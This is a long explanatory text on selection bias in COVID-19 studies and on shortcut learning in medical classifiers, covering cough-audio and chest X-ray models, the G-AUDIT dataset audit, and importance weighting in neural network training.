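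The estimate varied even more across other samples. According to Griffith and colleagues, an earlier and smaller version of the data gave an odds ratio above four, while among tested users the drugs looked mildly protective. The simplest explanation is that people entered the three samples in different ways. Patients on these drugs often have heart disease or diabetes, so they may worry more about the virus and be more willing to use a health app. People with symptoms may also be more likely to remember to report.

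A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such selection would have to be to produce the whole association. Suppose the app is used by 2% of people who neither take the drug nor have symptoms, 3% of those who only take the drug, and 3% of those who only have symptoms. If the two effects multiplied, 4.5% of people with both would use it, and there would be no false association. If 9% of them used it instead, selection alone would produce an association of (0.02 × 0.09)/(0.03 × 0.03) = 2, which is what the app's researchers reported.

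Those researchers searched many combinations of this kind and found that selection alone could explain their result. Nobody knows whether the real probabilities were like this. Selection could also have the opposite effect, because people with severe symptoms may be too ill to use an app.

Later studies used medical records. *Risk of severe COVID-19 disease with ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers* covered 8.28 million patients of English general practices. People taking ACE inhibitors were diagnosed with COVID-19 at a 29% lower rate than comparable people not taking them (hazard ratio 0.71). This sample did not depend on who downloaded an app, but a diagnosis still required a test.

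Morales, Conover and colleagues (2020), in *Renin–angiotensin system blockers and susceptibility to COVID-19*, used health records from Spain and the United States to compare patients on ACE inhibitors or ARBs with patients on other common blood-pressure drugs. This was a better comparison group because both groups had high blood pressure, so they had similar reasons to avoid infection, see a doctor or take a test. The hazard ratio was 0.98 (95% interval 0.84 to 1.14).

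Morales and colleagues also adjusted their estimates using up to 123 negative controls, which are outcomes that the drugs should not affect. An association between a drug and one of these outcomes indicates leftover bias. Their result is the most convincing of the three, and it supports the advice that patients should keep taking their medication.

### Who took a test in UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a research project that recruited about half a million British volunteers between 2006 and 2010. When doctors released test records in April 2020, 1,410 of 486,967 participants had a result. Griffith and colleagues compared those participants with the rest on 2,556 characteristics and found that 811 (32%) were associated with having taken a test, including frailty, medication, air pollution, blood pressure, diet and a genetic marker of ancestry. At the threshold they used, about 5% of these associations,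 or roughly 40, would be expected to be false.

Any of these characteristics could appear to be a risk factor for infection just because it affects who takes a test. Some of these associations may be real, but test records alone can't show which.

Selection also varied between studies. *Exploring the impact of selection bias in observational studies of COVID-19* (Millard, Fernández-Sanlés and colleagues, 2022) compared UK Biobank with a group of young adults whom researchers had followed since their birth in south-west England. The young adults reported infections in a questionnaire, while the Biobank data came from national records. More educated people were more likely to answer the questionnaire but less likely to have a test record. The direction also differed for current smokers. A correction that reduces bias in one dataset could therefore increase it in another.

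Millard and colleagues then studied body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. In UK Biobank, the odds of infection rose by 9% with each standard deviation increase in BMI when they compared people who tested positive with people who tested negative, and by 26% when they compared people who tested positive with everyone else, including people who weren't tested.

Selection could distort these figures, as shown by a simulated population in which BMI had no effect on infection, so the true odds ratio was 1. With a plausible selection mechanism, the comparison among tested people gave an odds ratio of 0.85, which made a higher BMI look protective. The 95% intervals contained the true value in only 3% of the simulations. Comparing people who tested positive with everyone else reduced the error, giving an odds ratio of 1.03. But this comparison introduces measurement error,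 because it counts infected people who never took a test as uninfected. Under a different selection mechanism, it gave an odds ratio of about 1.18.

Millard and colleagues concluded that a higher BMI probably raises the risk of infection, because plausible selection pushed the simulated estimates down and the real estimates were above 1. The argument is good if their assumptions about selection are roughly right, but some were uncertain.

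### The apparent protection of smokers

Early in the pandemic, several hospitals reported surprisingly few smokers among their COVID-19 patients. One analysis compared patients in China, the United States and Italy with national smoking rates and concluded that smoking protected people from hospitalisation. Berlin and Thomas (2020), in *Does Smoking Protect against Being Hospitalized for COVID-19?*, objected that hospitals record smoking poorly and that none of the studies had confirmed smoking status with a biochemical test. If patients hid their smoking or staff did not ask about it, measurement bias alone would make smokers look rare.

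Similar paradoxes were known long before COVID-19. Health Data Research UK's *We should be cautious about associations of patient characteristics* (2020) points out that among babies with a low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked are less likely to die. Smoking does not help these babies, but it is one cause of low birth weight, and the low-weight babies of non-smokers must be small for some other reason, which may be more dangerous.

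*Potential Bias in Assessing the Tobacco/Nicotine—COVID-19 Association* (Berlin, 2022) describes how a smoker's cough can make smoking appear to protect against COVID-19. Suppose there are 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers, with 200 infected people in each group, half of whom take a test. Among uninfected people, 5% of non-smokers and 15% of smokers take a test because of a cough. The non-smokers then have 100 positive and 490 negative tests, a positivity of 17%. The smokers have 100 positive and 1,470 negative tests, a positivity of 6%. Smoking appears to cut the risk of infection by nearly two thirds, although it has no effect in this example.

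Smoking can also be correlated with selection into a sample without causing it. Health workers smoke less than other people and were far more likely to be tested, so a sample with many infected health workers contains few infected smokers.

Griffith and colleagues explored how much bias selection could create if smoking had no effect on infection. They based their scenario on a French report and assumed that 27% of the population smoked but only 5% of the sample did. Of the combinations of selection probabilities they considered, 40% produced a false association of at least twofold in one direction or the other. This figure depends on the range they chose to search, so it is not the probability that the French finding was false. They also treated the 22-point gap between the smoking rates as the effect of smoking on the chance of selection, which is a different quantity. The simulation still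 shows that large false associations don't require unusual selection.

Other researchers tried to avoid confounding by using Mendelian randomisation, which compares people who carry more or fewer of the genetic variants that make smoking more likely. People inherit these variants at random, so their later income or habits cannot have influenced which ones they carry. Clift and colleagues applied the method to UK Biobank in 2021. People with a genetic tendency to smoke were 45% more likely to be infected and 60% more likely to go to hospital, according to Newshub's *Coronavirus* (2021). But the method has its own selection problem, because genes can influence who joins a gene bank, which makes participation a collider, as Glymour notes in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (2026).

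Evidence that smokers were at lower risk also came from outside hospitals. *Association between smoking, e-cigarette use and severe COVID-19* followed people in the community whose smoking status was already on record and found that smokers had a lower risk of infection and severe illness. Studies of the general population in Finland, Sweden and Norway also found fewer infections among smokers.

Caspersen, Hernáez and colleagues (2026), in *Cigarette smoking and SARS-CoV-2 infection*, studied 75,735 Norwegian parents, of whom 1,447 had a positive PCR test by May 2021. Everybody in Norway could get a test, and laboratories had to report positive results. People who had ever smoked had about the same odds of infection as those who never had (odds ratio 1.08, interval 0.96 to 1.20). Among current smokers, the odds of infection were lower for those who smoked more (odds ratio 0.78 per standard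 deviation of cigarettes per day). The study's genetic analyses did not show this association, giving odds ratios of 1.04 and 1.01.

Heavy smokers had fewer infections, and selection into testing does not easily explain this, because tobacco users in this group had taken tests slightly more often than others. Caspersen and colleagues suggest that parents may have underreported their smoking, and some of the genetic variants probably affect infection through factors other than smoking, such as education or weight. The researchers found no robust evidence that smoking causes or prevents infection. There is much stronger evidence that infected smokers have a higher risk of severe illness and death.

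### Air pollution in Denmark

In most of these cases, nobody could compare the selected sample with the whole population. Zhang, Andersen and colleagues (2025) did so for air pollution and deaths from COVID-19 in *Investigation of potential collider bias in estimating the association between long-term exposure*. They could because Denmark offered free PCR tests to all residents and uses a personal identification number to link each resident's address, test results, hospital stays and date of death. The table gives the hazard ratio of death for an increase of 0.55 micrograms per cubic metre in fine particles, about the difference between a fairly clean and a fairly polluted Danish address.

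| Group analysed | People | Hazard ratio | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All residents aged 30 or over | 3,721,810 | 1.23 | – |
| Infected people | 138,742 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| Hospital patients with COVID-19 | 11,270 | 1.04 | 1.12 |

A study of only the hospital patients would have found that air pollution had almost no effect on the risk of dying. People who end up in hospital despite breathing clean air often have some other problem, such as heart disease, that also raises their risk of dying. This makes clean air look less healthy among patients than it is.

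A collider explains only part of the drop, however. If pollution makes people more likely to catch the virus, a study that starts with infected people leaves out that part of pollution's effect on deaths. The hazard ratio of 1.08 may then be a fair estimate, but only of how pollution affects people who are already infected.

Zhang and colleagues used a national health survey to estimate each person's chance of infection or hospital admission, then reweighted the patients accordingly. This brought the estimates for fine particles close to the one for the whole population. It overcorrected for nitrogen dioxide, a gas from traffic, giving an estimate of 1.39 among infected people, 19% above the figure for the whole population. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the survey over-represented well-off city dwellers, who are also exposed to more of this gas.

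### What the corrections require

UK Biobank has some of the data needed for reweighting, because it recorded the age, weight and health of participants who never took a test. But it doesn't record whether a person had symptoms or how readily they seek medical care, which are two of the strongest influences on testing. It also cannot show how many untested participants were infected. Hospital records are even less suitable, because they contain nothing about people who stayed at home.

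In that situation, sensitivity analysis is the main option. A common summary is the E-value, the smallest strength of selection that could explain away an observed association. The finding is more credible if only an implausibly strong selection effect could do this, but researchers need information from outside the data to judge what is plausible. Negative controls can reveal selection, but a clean result does not prove that the sample is unbiased. The problem is also easy to overlook because, as Glymour notes, most checklists for judging the quality of published studies do not cover colliders.

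Researchers can avoid these difficulties by choosing in advance whom to follow and test. Berlin recommends following a random sample of smokers and non-smokers and testing everyone, with or without symptoms. Berlin thinks the quickest and cheapest option would have been to record smoking in the COVID-19 vaccine trials, which were already following large numbers of people.

Random samples are less useful for rare outcomes. If 1% of people are infected and 10% of those become severely ill, a random sample of 10,000 people contains about ten severe cases, far too few to compare health workers with others. Researchers could study deaths in Denmark only because its registers cover the whole country.

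### When a prediction model benefits from the bias

A false association is a serious problem when looking for causes, but it can be useful for prediction. Griffith and colleagues give the example of a model trained on London test data to predict who will test positive. It should also work in the North East of England if the same kinds of people take tests there, because selection will have created the same associations.

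The same would be true of a model trained on the 2,710 tested people in the health-worker example. It would learn a 10% risk of severe illness for health workers and a 53% risk for others, which would be accurate for the next person to arrive at the same test centre. If the government then offered tests to every infected person, the model would still predict a 53% risk for people outside health care, more than five times their true risk. Evaluating the model on held-out records from the original test centre would not reveal the error, because the people in those records were selected in the same way.

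## Cough classifiers for COVID-19 that learned who had been recruited

During the pandemic, many researchers tried to screen for COVID-19 by phone, training classifiers on recordings of coughs, breathing and speech. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, counted 93 papers published on the idea by July 2022. Of these, 75 reported an AUC or F1 score above 0.75, and 44 reported one above 0.90. Both scores measure how well a classifier performs, and 1 is perfect.

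Coppock and colleagues suspected that the classifiers were detecting something other than the virus, and collected their own data as part of the British government's response to the pandemic. Between March 2021 and March 2022, they invited people who had recently taken a PCR test to visit a website. Volunteers reported their symptoms and recorded themselves saying a sentence, breathing out sharply three times, coughing once and coughing three times in a row. After quality checks, the dataset covered 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive.

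Before the quality checks, there were 44,565 volunteers from REACT, the survey that swabbed a random sample of people in England, and 28,434 from NHS Test and Trace, the public testing service. People mostly used Test and Trace because they had symptoms, whereas REACT invited people whether or not they had symptoms. The REACT volunteers were also less likely to be infected.

The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance, including which participants would train the classifiers and which would test them. The best of the three kinds of model they tried was a neural network pretrained on about two million other audio clips, and it did best on the spoken sentence. When they divided all the participants at random into a training set and a test set, the network reached an AUC of 0.846 (95% interval 0.838 to 0.854), in line with the earlier papers.

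### What symptoms alone could predict

The table shows how well it works, in three groups, to ignore the recordings and guess that everyone with a symptom is infected. The general population is a hypothetical one in which 2% of people are infected. The last column describes a group that Coppock and colleagues built by matching, which is explained below.

| | Volunteers in the study | General population | Matched test set |
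|---|---|---|---|
| Infected people who have symptoms | 96% | 65% | 93% |
| Uninfected people who have symptoms | 27% | 20% | 93% |
| People with symptoms who are infected | 66% | 6% | 50% |
| AUC of guessing from symptoms | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The AUC of 0.85 comes from comparing pairs of volunteers, one infected and one not, and guessing that the one with symptoms is infected. In about 70% of pairs (0.96 × 0.73), only the infected person has symptoms, so the guess is right. In another 29%, both or neither have symptoms, and a coin toss is right half the time. The total is about 85%.

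The guess works so well among the volunteers mainly because infected people without symptoms are almost absent. They are about a third of all infected people but made up only 4% of the infected volunteers, because they rarely have a reason to take a test. Both infection and symptoms influence who gets tested, so testing is a collider, and studying only tested people makes the real link between infection and symptoms look stronger. A person with symptoms had a 66% chance of being infected in the study but would have a 6% chance in the general population.

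The audio classifier's score of 0.846 is almost the same as the score from symptoms alone. A classifier that recognised only symptoms, such as a blocked nose or a hoarse voice, could therefore have done as well, although this does not prove that the audio classifier worked that way.

### Why held-out recordings did not reveal the problem

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, which are examples set aside before training. This shows whether the classifier has memorised its training examples, but not whether those examples represent the people who will use it, because a random split gives both parts the same selection bias. If 96% of infected people and 27% of uninfected people have symptoms in the training data, roughly the same is true of the held-out data, so any rule that exploits the difference will also perform well there.

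Coppock and colleagues also built harder tests. One used only categories of people absent from the training set, such as those from certain places or with certain first languages. Another used only volunteers who joined after 29 November 2021, later than anyone in the training set.

| Test set | People | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 10,177 | 0.846 |
| Held-out categories of people | 11,121 | 0.800 |
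| Volunteers from after 29 November 2021 | 30,824 | 0.818 |
| Matched | 1,814 | 0.619 |
| Matched, from after 29 November 2021 | 4,196 | 0.621 |

The classifier scored 0.80 on new kinds of people and 0.82 on a later period, but in both tests infected volunteers still mostly had symptoms and uninfected ones mostly did not. The score fell sharply only when the researchers removed that difference. A developer who saw only the first two scores would reasonably conclude that the classifier generalised well.

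### Matching infected and uninfected people

Matching, a standard method in epidemiology, gives two groups the same mix of known characteristics. Coppock and colleagues sorted people into strata whose members had the same recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender, and answers to six yes-or-no questions about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and having any symptom at all. In each stratum, they kept everyone in the smaller group, infected or uninfected, and drew an equal number at random from the larger one. They then pooled the strata.

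Suppose one stratum contains women in their thirties who were recruited through Test and Trace and had a cough, 40 of them infected and 15 not. Matching keeps 15 of each. Another stratum contains women of the same age who were recruited through REACT and had no symptoms, 2 of them infected and 300 not. Matching keeps 2 of each. Before matching, 40 of the 55 women with a cough were infected, compared with 2 of the 302 without one. After matching, half of the women in each group are infected, so a cough no longer helps predict infection.

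In the real data, this left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people out of 11,121. The classifier's AUC on them was 0.619 (0.594 to 0.644), not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. For recordings of a single cough, the AUC fell from 0.790 on the random split to 0.561. The intervals for 84 of the 88 largest strata included 0.62, so the weak overall result did not mask a subgroup for which the classifier worked well.

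Removing the bias from the training data as well made little difference. A classifier trained on 2,599 people with COVID-19 and 2,599 matched people without it scored 0.635 on the matched test set and 0.604 on the later one. But matching had cut the training set to a fifth of its former size, which weakens the evidence against a detectable sound of COVID-19. The researchers judged the remaining data to be about the minimum for training a modern audio model. They recommend planning for matching during recruitment, so that less data is discarded.

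Matching removes only the differences that investigators recorded and chose to match on. The questionnaire also asked about fatigue, headache and fever, but the matching used these only as part of whether someone had any symptom, so infected people in the matched set may still have had them more often. A "yes" for cough could mean a tickle or a cough that keeps somebody awake. People may also have left out symptoms, or the two groups may have recorded themselves in different surroundings.

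Coppock and colleagues looked for such remaining differences by replacing each infected person's recording, represented as a list of acoustic measurements, with the most similar one from an uninfected person. This swap should remove any sound that only infected people make, so a classifier that relied only on such sounds should fall to an AUC of 0.50. A simpler classifier's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.55, which suggests that part of its score came from something other than infection. They describe the evidence as inconclusive, so the remaining AUC of 0.62 could reflect a faint effect of the virus, unrecorded differences between the groups, or both.

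Matching also removes some legitimate signal, because COVID-19 does cause coughs and a classifier can detect them. The score of 0.619 measures how much the recordings add to what people can report about themselves. It doesn't predict how well the classifier would do among ordinary people, because no real population has equally many infected and uninfected people with each set of symptoms.

### A simulated general population

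To estimate how well the audio classifier would perform in ordinary use, Coppock and colleagues sampled people from their test sets to resemble the general population. They set the share with symptoms at 65% among the infected and at 10%, 20% or 30% among the uninfected, and balanced both groups by age and gender. They then compared the classifier with a model that used only symptoms and personal details such as age and smoking, and with a model that combined both approaches.

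| Uninfected people with symptoms | AUC from audio | AUC from symptoms | AUC from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

The recordings did worse than the questionnaire in every version. Adding them to the questionnaire improved the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03, so the combined model ranked two or three more pairs in every hundred correctly. The gain in the middle row, from 0.757 to 0.787, is far too large to be due to chance and could be useful in a test that costs almost nothing.

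The source of the gap is less certain. The researchers balanced the simulated population by age, gender and symptoms but did not report balancing it by recruitment route, so differences between REACT and Test and Trace volunteers could have contributed. The symptom model was also a fairly weak comparison because it used neither fever nor a changed sense of smell. The questionnaire recorded both, and loss of smell had been a strong sign of infection in Santa Clara. Including these two symptoms in the model might have closed the gap.

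The AUC also says little about whether a test does more good than harm. Coppock and colleagues therefore calculated an expected utility, measured in infections prevented per test. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $R$ the number of people whom an infected person would otherwise infect, and $\varepsilon$ the cost of isolating one person, expressed in infections, then

$$\text{utility} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} \times (R - \varepsilon) - (1-\pi)\times(1-\text{specificity})\times\varepsilon$$

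This version leaves out the extra infections that a false negative may cause. In a group of 1,000 people with a prevalence of 2%, asking everybody with symptoms to isolate would isolate 13 of the 20 infected people and 196 of the 980 others. If $R$ is 1 and isolating a person does as much harm as 0.02 infections, the policy prevents 13 infections and does harm equal to about 4, a net gain of about 9. If isolating a person does as much harm as 0.2 infections, the harm equals about 42 infections and outweighs the benefit.

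By this measure, whether the questionnaire worked better alone or with audio depended on the prevalence, $R$ and the cost of isolation. The evidence gives no general reason to add recordings, and the case for using them in place of questions is even weaker. Coppock and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as monitoring people who are not filling in a form or who have a motive to lie about their symptoms.

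Coppock's team repeated the comparison on recordings that Han's team published in 2022. Han's team had roughly balanced the ages and genders of infected and uninfected people, but 84% of the infected people had symptoms, compared with 49% of the uninfected. On Han's test set, a symptom model scored 0.81, Coppock's audio classifier 0.68, and Han's own classifier 0.66. The test set had only about 200 people, but the gap is wide.

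### Chest X-rays and the letters on the film

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that chest X-ray classifiers also depended on how researchers had gathered the images, even though an X-ray shows the lungs themselves. Several highly rated systems had learned from images in which every positive case came from one source and every negative case from another. They rebuilt such a dataset with 408 images of COVID-19 patients, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images taken at a single American hospital before the pandemic.

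They also assembled a dataset that looked fairer, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain. They trained a neural network on each dataset and tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other.

The networks had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset and between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other dataset. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better at new hospitals. Counting as positive only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not help either.

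This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues mapped the pixels that most influenced each prediction. Some were in the lungs, but others were at the edges of the image, on arrows that authors had drawn for publication, and on the small letters that radiographers place on a film to mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

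A map shows where a model is sensitive but does not establish that a feature changes its answer, so the researchers edited the images. In one test, they swapped the letters on a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to about 50%. It lowered the probability for the positive image only from more than 99.9% to 98.7%, so the network was using other features too. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted risk, because the positive images tended to show them there.

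The networks had probably learned something about the disease as well. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to alter negative images until they looked positive. This network made the lungs cloudier, as COVID-19 does, but it also changed the letters and borders in the images.

Testing at a new hospital exposed the problem here, but it can miss a shortcut that works in both places. Networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam nearly as well at new hospitals as at the old ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, it can raise the score at new hospitals even if the network detects no sign of disease in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore think that real signs of the disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance, less than the score at new hospitals suggests.

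Matching cannot fix a dataset like this. A stratum for the American hospital would contain 112,120 negative images and no positive ones, so matching would keep none of them. Reweighting fails for the same reason. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked. The cough data had a milder form of the problem, because both recruitment routes brought in some infected and some uninfected people.

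The same account says that doctors rarely or never relied on these X-ray systems to diagnose patients, partly because PCR tests were available. But *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* says shortcut learning was a major reason that a systematic review found a lack of clinically viable models a year into the pandemic. It adds that collecting more images does not necessarily help.

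Better data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers that look for one property of an image at a time. Sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from the Spanish project that had supplied DeGrave's positive images, so the trouble in DeGrave's dataset may have come from pairing those images with negative ones from a different collection. However, checking two properties can't rule out problems with others.

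### Auditing a dataset before training

All these researchers found the shortcut after somebody had trained a model. A team from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration has developed G-AUDIT, a method to search the data for such shortcuts before a model is trained (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025). The work appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

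G-AUDIT takes each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of an image, and calculates two numbers. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the image, text or record itself. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high. Utility is based on mutual information:

$$\text{MI}(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

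$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label $Y$, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about it once the attribute $A$ is known. The result is zero if the attribute gives no information about the label. For detectability, Drenkow and colleagues train a model to predict the attribute from the data and calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. If a disease changes the appearance of the images, they do this separately for sick and healthy patients, so that the model can't infer the attribute from the disease.

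They tested the method on a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, which developers use to train classifiers for skin cancer.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

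The year and size of an image can indicate which clinic or camera produced it, though they are not features of the mole itself, and some clinics see far more cancer than others. It is surprising that image size was detectable, because the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit. Traces of the original camera evidently survived the resizing. Skin colour was fairly detectable but carried almost no information about the label, so the audit did not flag it as a shortcut.

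To estimate how much damage a shortcut could do, they added an artificial mark to the images and made it agree with the label to a chosen degree. They then trained a classifier and tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched what they had measured for the riskiest real attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This drop is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because the mark is perfectly visible and a real camera effect would rarely reverse completely at a new clinic.

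The audit also covered 5,201 short passages from medical notes, labelled for language that stigmatises patients. In two of the three tasks, clinical specialty was more informative about the label than race or sex. In 34,386 intensive-care records, where the task was to predict death, highly detectable attributes included ventilator use and a missing temperature reading. Ventilator use may be a sound reason to expect a higher risk of death, while a missing reading may reflect a hospital's habits more than the patient's condition. Drenkow and colleagues accept that they can't distinguish these cases from the numbers and that a medical expert has to judge each attribute.

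An audit is also limited to recorded attributes. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a skin-cancer dataset in which one clinic often placed a ruler beside a lesion. If the records don't mention the ruler, the audit can detect it only through a related recorded attribute, such as the clinic or the camera.

Coppock and colleagues calculated the mutual information between symptoms and infection, the quantity on which utility is based. It was 0.26 among their volunteers but would be only 0.01 in the general population. An audit of the volunteers would flag symptoms, but a doctor would probably accept a cough as a valid sign of COVID-19. To find out that the association was much too strong, the researchers needed to know how many infected and uninfected people outside the study have symptoms, which the volunteers' data could not show.

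## Reweighting training data: image classifiers and hospital prediction models

Matching removed the exaggerated link between symptoms and infection from the cough recordings, but it also cut the training set to a fifth of its size. Reweighting keeps every record and weights its contribution to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. This method, called importance weighting, is the standard remedy for distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

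### Weights in the training loss

Let $p(x)$ be the share of training records with features $x$, $q(x)$ the share of the target population with those features, and $L(x)$ the model's average loss on such cases. The average loss in the target population is then

$$\sum_x q(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x p(x) \times \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \times L(x)$$

because $p(x)$ cancels on the right. The right-hand side is a weighted average over the training records, and $q(x)/p(x)$ is the weight that Cortes and colleagues used, written as a ratio of shares. Training that minimises this average also minimises the loss in the target population.

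Suppose a dataset holds 900 younger and 100 older patients, and the model will serve a population that is half young and half old. The model is wrong about 10% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones, so its error rate in the dataset is 12%. To match the target population, each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each older one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error rate is 20%, the correct figure for that population.

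As in the car-ownership survey, the correction requires that selection depend only on $x$ and that the dataset include every kind of case in the population. If the dataset and the population differ only in their mix of features, the difference is called covariate shift. Under label shift, outcomes occur at different rates in the two, but cases with the same outcome look the same. The weight is then $q(y)/p(y)$.

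### The cost in precision

The 100 older patients carry half of the total weight, so chance variation among them has a large effect on the result. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish measures the cost. If records vary equally and independently with variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w^2 / (\sum w)^2$. An unweighted average of $n$ records has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The two are equal when

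$$n = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the 1,000 records have an effective sample size of 360. With 990 younger patients and 10 older ones, it would be about 40. Kish's formula accounts only for random error and assumes the weights are right. The vaccine surveys had effective sample sizes below 10 mostly because of bias, which the formula leaves out.

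A developer could instead discard 800 of the younger patients and train on 100 from each age group, but that leaves only 200 records, so weighting seems clearly better. A developer could also cap the largest weights, which lets some bias back in but reduces the random error. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, proved that with a well-chosen cap, a model's predictions can improve faster as data is added than they do with the exact weights.

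### Cats, dogs and weights of 256 to 1

A weighted loss is a good estimate of how a model would do in the target population, but training on it does not always produce a different model from unweighted training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. For each of 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, they trained nine networks from different random starting points. A network with a heavy weight on dogs should label more photographs as dogs.

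Early in training, it did. But the networks continued for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and by the end there was no clear relationship between the weights and the share of test images that a network called dogs. The networks also agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, while 78% of networks with identical weights and different starting points did. (The 82% is slightly flattering, because each weighting's label was a majority vote of its nine networks.)

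The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. But the predictions of the models with the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. So in ordinary use the weights would still have had an effect, and the size of that effect would have depended on when the developer stopped training.

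The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images in each class the wrong label. They ran this test because a photograph normally makes clear whether it shows a cat. A perfect classifier would then give the same answers whatever the mix of animals, and the weights would have nothing to correct. With some labels wrong, a photograph no longer determined its label with certainty.

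They also removed some of the images of one animal and gave the remaining ones more weight to compensate, but the networks still favoured the more common animal. Discarding images to equalise the numbers may therefore work where weighting fails, although weighting gives a larger effective sample size under Kish's formula. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift (2025)* repeated the work on CIFAR-10 and also found that the effect of weighting faded.

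### Why the effect of the weights fades

A simple model can't fit every training example, so the weights on the examples determine which ones it gets wrong. A large neural network can classify every training image correctly, which leaves no training errors for the weights to shift from some images to others.

Its loss is still not zero, however, and the way training reduces the rest explains the fading. Suppose images differ in a single measurement, and the training data consist of a cat at 0 and a dog at 10. The model places a boundary at $b$ and calls everything above it a dog. Its score for each animal is the distance from the boundary multiplied by a steepness $a$, which represents the model's confidence. With the usual loss, called cross-entropy, a correctly classified image with a high score $z$ adds about $e^{-z}$. If the dog has a weight of 256, the total is

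$$256\,e^{-a(10-b)} + e^{-ab}$$

For a given steepness $a$, the loss is smallest when the boundary is at $b = 5 - 2.77/a$. At a steepness of 1 the best boundary is 2.2, so the weight has greatly enlarged the region classified as dog. At 10 it is 4.7, and at 100 it is 4.97. Once both animals are on the correct side, a steeper model always has a lower loss, so training keeps raising $a$ and the boundary moves back toward the midpoint, where it would have been without weights.

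That midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples of each class. It depends only on the positions of the examples, so 256 copies of the dog would not move it. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that unweighted training leads a linear classifier to this boundary when some boundary separates the classes perfectly. Xu, Ye and Ruan later extended the result to weighted training.

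The example also explains why L2 regularisation, a common technique, preserves the effect of the weights. It penalises large parameters, which stops the steepness from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored some of the weights' influence, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. The strength of the correction therefore depends on the size of the penalty, and nobody has a principled rule for choosing that size to match a given shift.

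### A loss function that keeps the weights

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the shape of the loss, not the size of the network. Because $e^{-z}$ falls so fast, a weight of 256 is worth only about 5.5 points of score, and that becomes negligible as scores grow. They replaced it with a loss that falls more slowly, such as $1/z$. In the example, the total becomes

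$$\frac{256}{a(10-b)} + \frac{1}{ab}$$

The steepness now divides both terms equally, so it has no effect on the best boundary, which is 0.59 however long training continues.

They tested this on two sets of images. In the first, cats outnumbered dogs by ten to one in training but not in the test. The second was a small part of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task was to tell blond from dark hair. The four combinations of hair colour and sex had between 33 and 1,446 training images each, and all four had the same number of test images. The table gives the average accuracy on the test images. "Larger weights" are the usual weights raised to a power of 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the portraits.

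| Loss and weights | Cats and dogs | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no weights | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| Cross-entropy, usual weights | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| New loss, no weights | 56.4% | 78.5% |
| New loss, usual weights | 60.4% | 80.7% |
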